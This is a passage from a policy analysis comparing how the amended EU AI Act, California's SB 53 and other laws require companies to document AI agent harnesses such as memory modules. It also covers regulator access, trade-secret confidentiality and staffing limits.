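If the company had bought its memory module from a supplier, it might not know how the module works. Under the European Union's AI Act, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the company and its supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply, and either can be fined for failing to do so. The rule exempts suppliers that publish their tools under an open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

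None of these documentation duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. A system already on sale by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The company could launch its applicant agent in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to private employers without a technical file. Harnesses change often, so authorities will soon have to decide whether a new memory rule is a significant change, and companies that want to keep the exemption will have a reason to call it minor.

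### General-purpose models and their makers' agents

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and often power other companies' products. These rules already apply to new models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says on a question-and-answer page that providers must write technical documentation and make it available to companies that build on their models. The invoice agent's developer would receive information about the model it rents, but the model's provider would not have to document the developer's memory module.

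*Article 91*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts, if the documents are insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk. This power has applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

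For such an evaluation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission order access to source code, weights and the computers that host the model, at any level available to the provider's own employees. This is more access than OpenAI gives its embedded assessors, and the provider can't negotiate the scope. The Commission can also make the provider turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

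The same regulation could exclude some experienced evaluators, because the Commission must consider any contract with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months when it judges whether an expert is independent. The regulation doesn't ban organisations that have recently worked inside the leading companies, but they may find it hard to qualify.

Article 92 covers the model, so it is poorly suited to examining a secret harness. The 2026 amendments gave regulators a better way to examine one when the agent's model and harness come from the same company, as with ChatGPT Agent or Claude Code. With some exceptions, including critical infrastructure, the amending regulation makes the Commission's AI Office the only authority that supervises the provider of such a system. The office can order the company to give access to the system and explain it. It can also inspect the company's premises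 in the EU, copy records and question staff there.

If OpenAI sold the applicant agent, the AI Office could use these powers to examine its memory module. The conditions in Article 74 would still apply to source code. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but an order backed by a formal decision is binding, and the office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company refuses. The invoice company rents its model from someone else, so a national authority would supervise its version of the agent.

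The AI Office can use these powers only to enforce duties in the Act. It could not order Anthropic to explain Claude Code's memory merely because researchers wanted to replicate a benchmark score.

### Keeping the file secret

Everyone who applies the AI Act, including authorities, the bodies that certify products, and any outside experts, must protect the trade secrets they see, including source code (*Article 78*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Authorities must also secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it (*Article 78 Confidentiality*, Springlex). Confidentiality is meant to help EU and national authorities cooperate constructively and trust each other, according to *Recital 167* on the European Commission's website.

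A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies in practice. A regulator must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary", a term the Act does not define, while a company can often obstruct access just by claiming confidentiality.

The Commission's July 2026 regulation addresses part of this criticism. In proceedings that could lead to a fine for a model provider, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify every claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also override a valid claim when disclosure serves a more important interest, after giving the company a week to object.

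These rules govern what the Commission may show to others. They don't cover what a company must show the Commission, or a national authority investigating the applicant agent. The Oxford criticism is therefore still reasonable for most high-risk systems. But Article 78 does not itself entitle a company to refuse a valid request, since Article 74 gives the authority access to the documentation and then requires the authority to keep it confidential.

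Other companies' lawyers may also see a secret file. If the Commission accused a model provider of breaking the rules and had the invoice company's memory settings in its evidence, the provider would have a right to defend itself. Its own staff would see a redacted version, but a few named outside lawyers and experts could normally read the original, under terms that forbid them to share it with the provider. If one of them joined the provider or another company in the same market within three years of the investigation, the Commission would have to be told, and that person would have to confirm that they no longer had access to the documents.

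### California's redaction rule

California's SB 53 has a clearer rule on redaction but requires much less documentation. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its starting date as January 1, 2026. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the invoice company would have no obligations under it.

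California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models. For each new model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, the developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

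Suppose a large developer runs research agents internally, and its framework relies on a secret memory module that deletes suspicious instructions. The developer could remove the paragraph about the deletion rule, but it would have to replace it with something like "design of a memory filter, removed to protect cybersecurity", so readers would still learn that the filter exists. The redaction rule does not require the developer to file the full paragraph with the state. The Attorney General, who enforces the law's penalties according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), would probably have to ask for it during an investigation.

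Developers give the state some information in confidence. Every three months, large developers normally send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All developers of these models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff who need the internal-use reports may read them. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised information about incidents each year.

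Neither report has to describe the harness, so a developer could comply with both requirements without mentioning the memory module. The first report is only a summary, and an incident report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies.

### Colorado, South Korea and federal policy

Colorado's SB 26-189 could apply to the applicant agent. According to Gertler and colleagues, developers must provide documentation for technology that materially influences consequential decisions about people, which are likely to include hiring. South Korea's AI Basic Act sets transparency or reporting rules for the systems and companies it covers. Neither law contains a standard list of harness components, so a developer might comply without explaining how its memory module selects what to retrieve.

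The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before the standards exist. They might examine a secret memory module if their contracts covered it.

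Members of Congress want a regulator with stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

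Only the third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator there might be able to inspect a memory module without taking a copy, depending on the access the final law grants. The proposal is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### No common harness record

Gertler and colleagues found that none of the laws they examined in the EU, Colorado, South Korea and California requires a standard record of a harness. Annex IV of the EU AI Act comes closest because it covers software components and their design. But two companies could both comply with it and still produce files that an official could not easily compare. For example, one might describe its permission rules under human oversight and the other under cybersecurity.

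The laws also handle changes to a system poorly. Annex IV requires a description of "relevant changes made by the provider", and the provider first decides which changes are relevant. The wording does not clearly cover a customer who raises an approval limit, or an agent that edits its own instructions during a run. Gertler and colleagues designed their run records for such changes.

The EU could fill much of this gap without passing another law. The Commission must produce the simplified documentation form for smaller companies and guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Either could include separate fields for memory, permissions and the other components. A simplified form with good questions might reveal more about an agent than a long file organised to suit its developer.

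### The trade-secret objection

Developers argue that disclosure rules could make them lose their trade secrets. Martinez, writing on the website of the *American University Business Law Review*, applies this argument to SB 53. Developers often use information from other companies under confidentiality agreements, and the law lets them redact only published documents. A developer might therefore have to either submit an incomplete filing or break a confidentiality agreement.

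The objection is strong when a law requires publication, because a competitor could copy the invoice agent's rule for ranking past disputes and the company could not make the rule secret again. A confidential filing gives the competitor nothing unless someone leaks it or the law lets officials pass it on. SB 53 also requires only summaries and short incident reports, so a developer can usually comply without including a partner's source code.

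Giving regulators confidential material still carries some risk. California officials may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and need only "strongly consider" the danger to trade secrets before they do. Attackers may also target any organisation that collects valuable files, as METR's two security incidents in 2026 showed. An EU-wide system could leave copies of confidential files with national authorities, certifiers and outside experts.

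These risks are a good reason to limit the number of copies, but a weaker reason to withhold information from the regulator entirely. Article 74 allows remote access, so the company could let an official read the memory settings and run tests on the company's servers. The official's report would need to state what the settings did, but it would not need to reproduce them.

### Whether anyone reads the files

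A confidential filing protects the public only if the regulator has staff who can understand it. METR's assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly 27.5 person-weeks. If 20 technical experts each worked 44 weeks a year on nothing else, they could complete about 32 assessments of that size a year, roughly one for each of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index.

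The EU's experience supports this worry. The amending regulation gives delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so staffing still depends on future budgets. The office can also hire outside experts and recover the cost of supervision from companies that break the rules.

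When a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a company, the office has up to four months to reply. In less than seven weeks in spring 2026, Anthropic made and reversed three changes that affected Claude Code's quality. Investigators who started four months after a complaint might therefore find a different harness from the one that prompted it. The office can order a company to preserve its data and documents, but it would have to do so early enough to capture the version that caused the problem.

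A file that nobody reads at first can still be useful later. If the applicant agent's file described a memory module that deleted decisions after 12 months, and investigators found that the module kept them for three years, they would have written evidence of a false statement. They would also have an account of the design from before anyone knew what had gone wrong. By then, though, the agent might already have rejected thousands of applicants because of old decisions.

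A standard harness record would let a small staff catch some of these problems sooner. If it had a separate field for how long each agent keeps its memories, an official could search every file for unusually long retention periods and investigate those agents first.
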